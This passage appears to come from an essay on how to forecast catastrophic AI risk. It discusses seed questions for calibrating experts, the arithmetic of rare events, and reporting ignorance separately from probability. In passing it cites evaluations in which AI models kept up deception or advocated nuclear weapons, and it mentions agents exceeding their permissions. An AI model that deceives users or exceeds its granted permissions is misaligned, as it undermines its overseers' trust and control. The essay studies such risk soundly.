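After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their risk estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Their estimates of the risk given the imagined future results also moved closer together. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so they may have converged partly by imitating one another.

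### What could test experts on loss of control

Seed questions about loss of control would have to cover how AI systems behave now. An analyst could ask how often the next version of a named model will deceive its users in a published evaluation, or how many cases of AI agents exceeding their permissions a public database will list next quarter. The answers would be known soon. If an expert's ranges were far too narrow for today's systems, the analyst would have little reason to give that expert much weight in forecasts about later ones.

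Questions about evaluation results and incident counts need care. A developer may change an evaluation between releases. Incident counts can rise because more people use AI agents or because more users report problems, and the analyst will rarely know how many tasks the agents performed without incident.

The bigger difficulty is that the rate of a behavior in tests may be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites evidence that AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time and a study in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. He argues that experts still do not know when a model would deceive people outside such a test, how society would respond, how a real nuclear crisis would develop, or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice. Those unknowns matter more to the risk of catastrophe than whether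 models advocated nuclear weapons in 95% or 85% of simulations.

The biology results support this argument. AI outscored experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting but did not noticeably help novices finish the laboratory work. Researchers found that gap by running a trial, but nobody can run an equivalent trial for a loss of control that ends in catastrophe.

Smaller disasters would be more relevant evidence. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. But the panel's members most often expect such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so we might learn little from it about which experts understand loss of control. The question would also provide only one yes-or-no answer, possibly decades after people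 needed the weights.

### Three hundred cases to see one event

Rare events are hard to test even when the cases are relevant. Suppose an expert says that something happens in 1 case in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100. The chance of seeing at least one event in *n* independent cases is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, so it takes 299 cases. With 20 cases, there is an 82% chance of seeing nothing, and the expert's claim would then look fine.

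Even then, one event would not refute the expert. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one event in 299 cases. To tell the two rates apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way, an analyst would need about 630 cases and would reject the expert's figure after three or more events.

The institute's panel gives figures that differ by about this much. Its median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The world will go through that period only once. Even if each year counted as a case, collecting 299 cases would take three centuries, and AI systems would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

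The same arithmetic limits ordinary seed questions about quantities. They test an expert's 5% and 95% quantiles, and the truth should fall outside that range about one time in ten. They barely test her 99.9% quantile. If the truth exceeded that value 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, she would have to answer 299 independent seed questions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Few panels answer even 50. Using ordinary seeds to judge a 1-in-1,000 risk therefore requires more extrapolation than the dike study, where experts went from ordinary water levels to extreme ones.

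A developer can run the same test on one AI system thousands of times and measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 in that test. But every run shares whatever makes the test unrealistic, so the extra runs add little evidence about the rate elsewhere.

### When no seed seems relevant

Under Cooke and Goossens' rule, a study without relevant seeds has to aim for a census or a political consensus instead of rational consensus. Catastrophic loss of control seems to fall under this rule for now. To use performance weights, whoever commissions the study would have to believe that people who predict evaluation results well are also better at predicting a catastrophe, and there is hardly any evidence for that. Cooke and Goossens also require that relevant theories and measurements exist. If today's evaluations are too remote from a catastrophe to provide seeds, they may also be too remote to make anyone an expert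 on it, and a census would then record opinions rather than expertise.

With a census or a political consensus, the answer also depends on who takes part. Lohn cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The average would be about 12.6% on a panel split evenly between the two groups, but about 2.6% if only one member in ten came from the concerned group. Negotiating how many seats each side gets would almost amount to negotiating the result, so publishing the two answers separately would be more informative.

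Other researchers would split the problem into parts and test the ones they can. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that analysts map each step from a hazard to the harm and estimate its likelihood, accounting for how the steps depend on one another. It treats a capability score as an input to such a model, not as a measure of risk. It also calls for "scalable, calibrated expert judgment" and for tested ways to estimate real-world risk from laboratory evaluations. The cyberattack models follow this approach, and there are plausible seed questions for some of their inputs.

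Splitting the problem shows which estimates have been tested and where experts disagree. If two experts agree about novices' laboratory skills but differ a hundredfold on how many would attempt an attack, more laboratory trials will not resolve their disagreement.

But the untested parts can still account for most of the uncertainty in the final estimate. Suppose a risk is the product of a testable factor and an untestable one. The top of the range is four times the bottom for the testable factor and 1,000 times the bottom for the untestable one. If both are lognormal and independent, the top of the range for the product is about 1,150 times the bottom. Knowing the testable factor exactly would reduce that ratio only to 1,000. Good scores on the testable steps could therefore make the final estimate look much better supported than it is.

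The two positions are compatible if the analyst treats the parts of a risk model differently. In a biological model, seed questions could help the analyst choose or weight the experts who estimate novices' skills. For the number of attackers, the analyst could report the spread of opinion and say that nobody has tested it. The result would be more informative than a single survey question about epidemics, though it would not be rational consensus on the total risk. This approach would help less with loss of control, because experts can be tested on so few of the steps.

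### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn thinks a single probability is a poor way to express a risk that nobody understands well. He compares the problem to a die with a star on one face, nothing on two others, and three faces hidden. One face in six is known to have a star, which he calls a belief of 1/6. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. Someone who judged only by the three visible faces would give a probability of 1/3.

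He proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. The probability is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which would mean claiming to know everything relevant. Another might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which would mean claiming to know almost nothing. A policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell them apart.

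This could also change what a disagreement is about. The sceptics' 0.1% fits the numbers 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's 25% fits 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Both groups would then see equally little evidence that a catastrophe is coming (0.0005), but would differ over how much evidence there is against it (0.4995 versus 0.0015). Lohn made these numbers up to show what is possible, and he thinks the two groups' actual arguments suggest their beliefs differ too.

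Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' judgments can give very different results. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If neither knows how to divide the rest between catastrophe and safety, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the rest to safety, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule. The analyst would have to ask the experts how much they think they don't know, because guessing could change the answer tenfold.

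These numbers are also harder to check than a range. An expert who is unsure about a measurable quantity can give a wider 90% range, and her answers to the seed questions show whether her ranges are wide enough. No measurement can show that she should have put her ignorance about a catastrophe at 0.7 instead of 0.9. Lohn expects the main benefit to be clearer communication, not greater accuracy.

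Seed questions might still have a small role. Lohn suggests that an analyst could discount an expert's statement according to the expert's reliability. If an expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of none, and the analyst considers her 30% reliable, the statement becomes 6% for catastrophe, 24% against and 70% ignorance. The analyst would have reason to discount her more if she did poorly on adjacent seed questions. Good performance would be a weaker reason to discount her less, since she could predict every evaluation correctly and still know nothing about the catastrophe.
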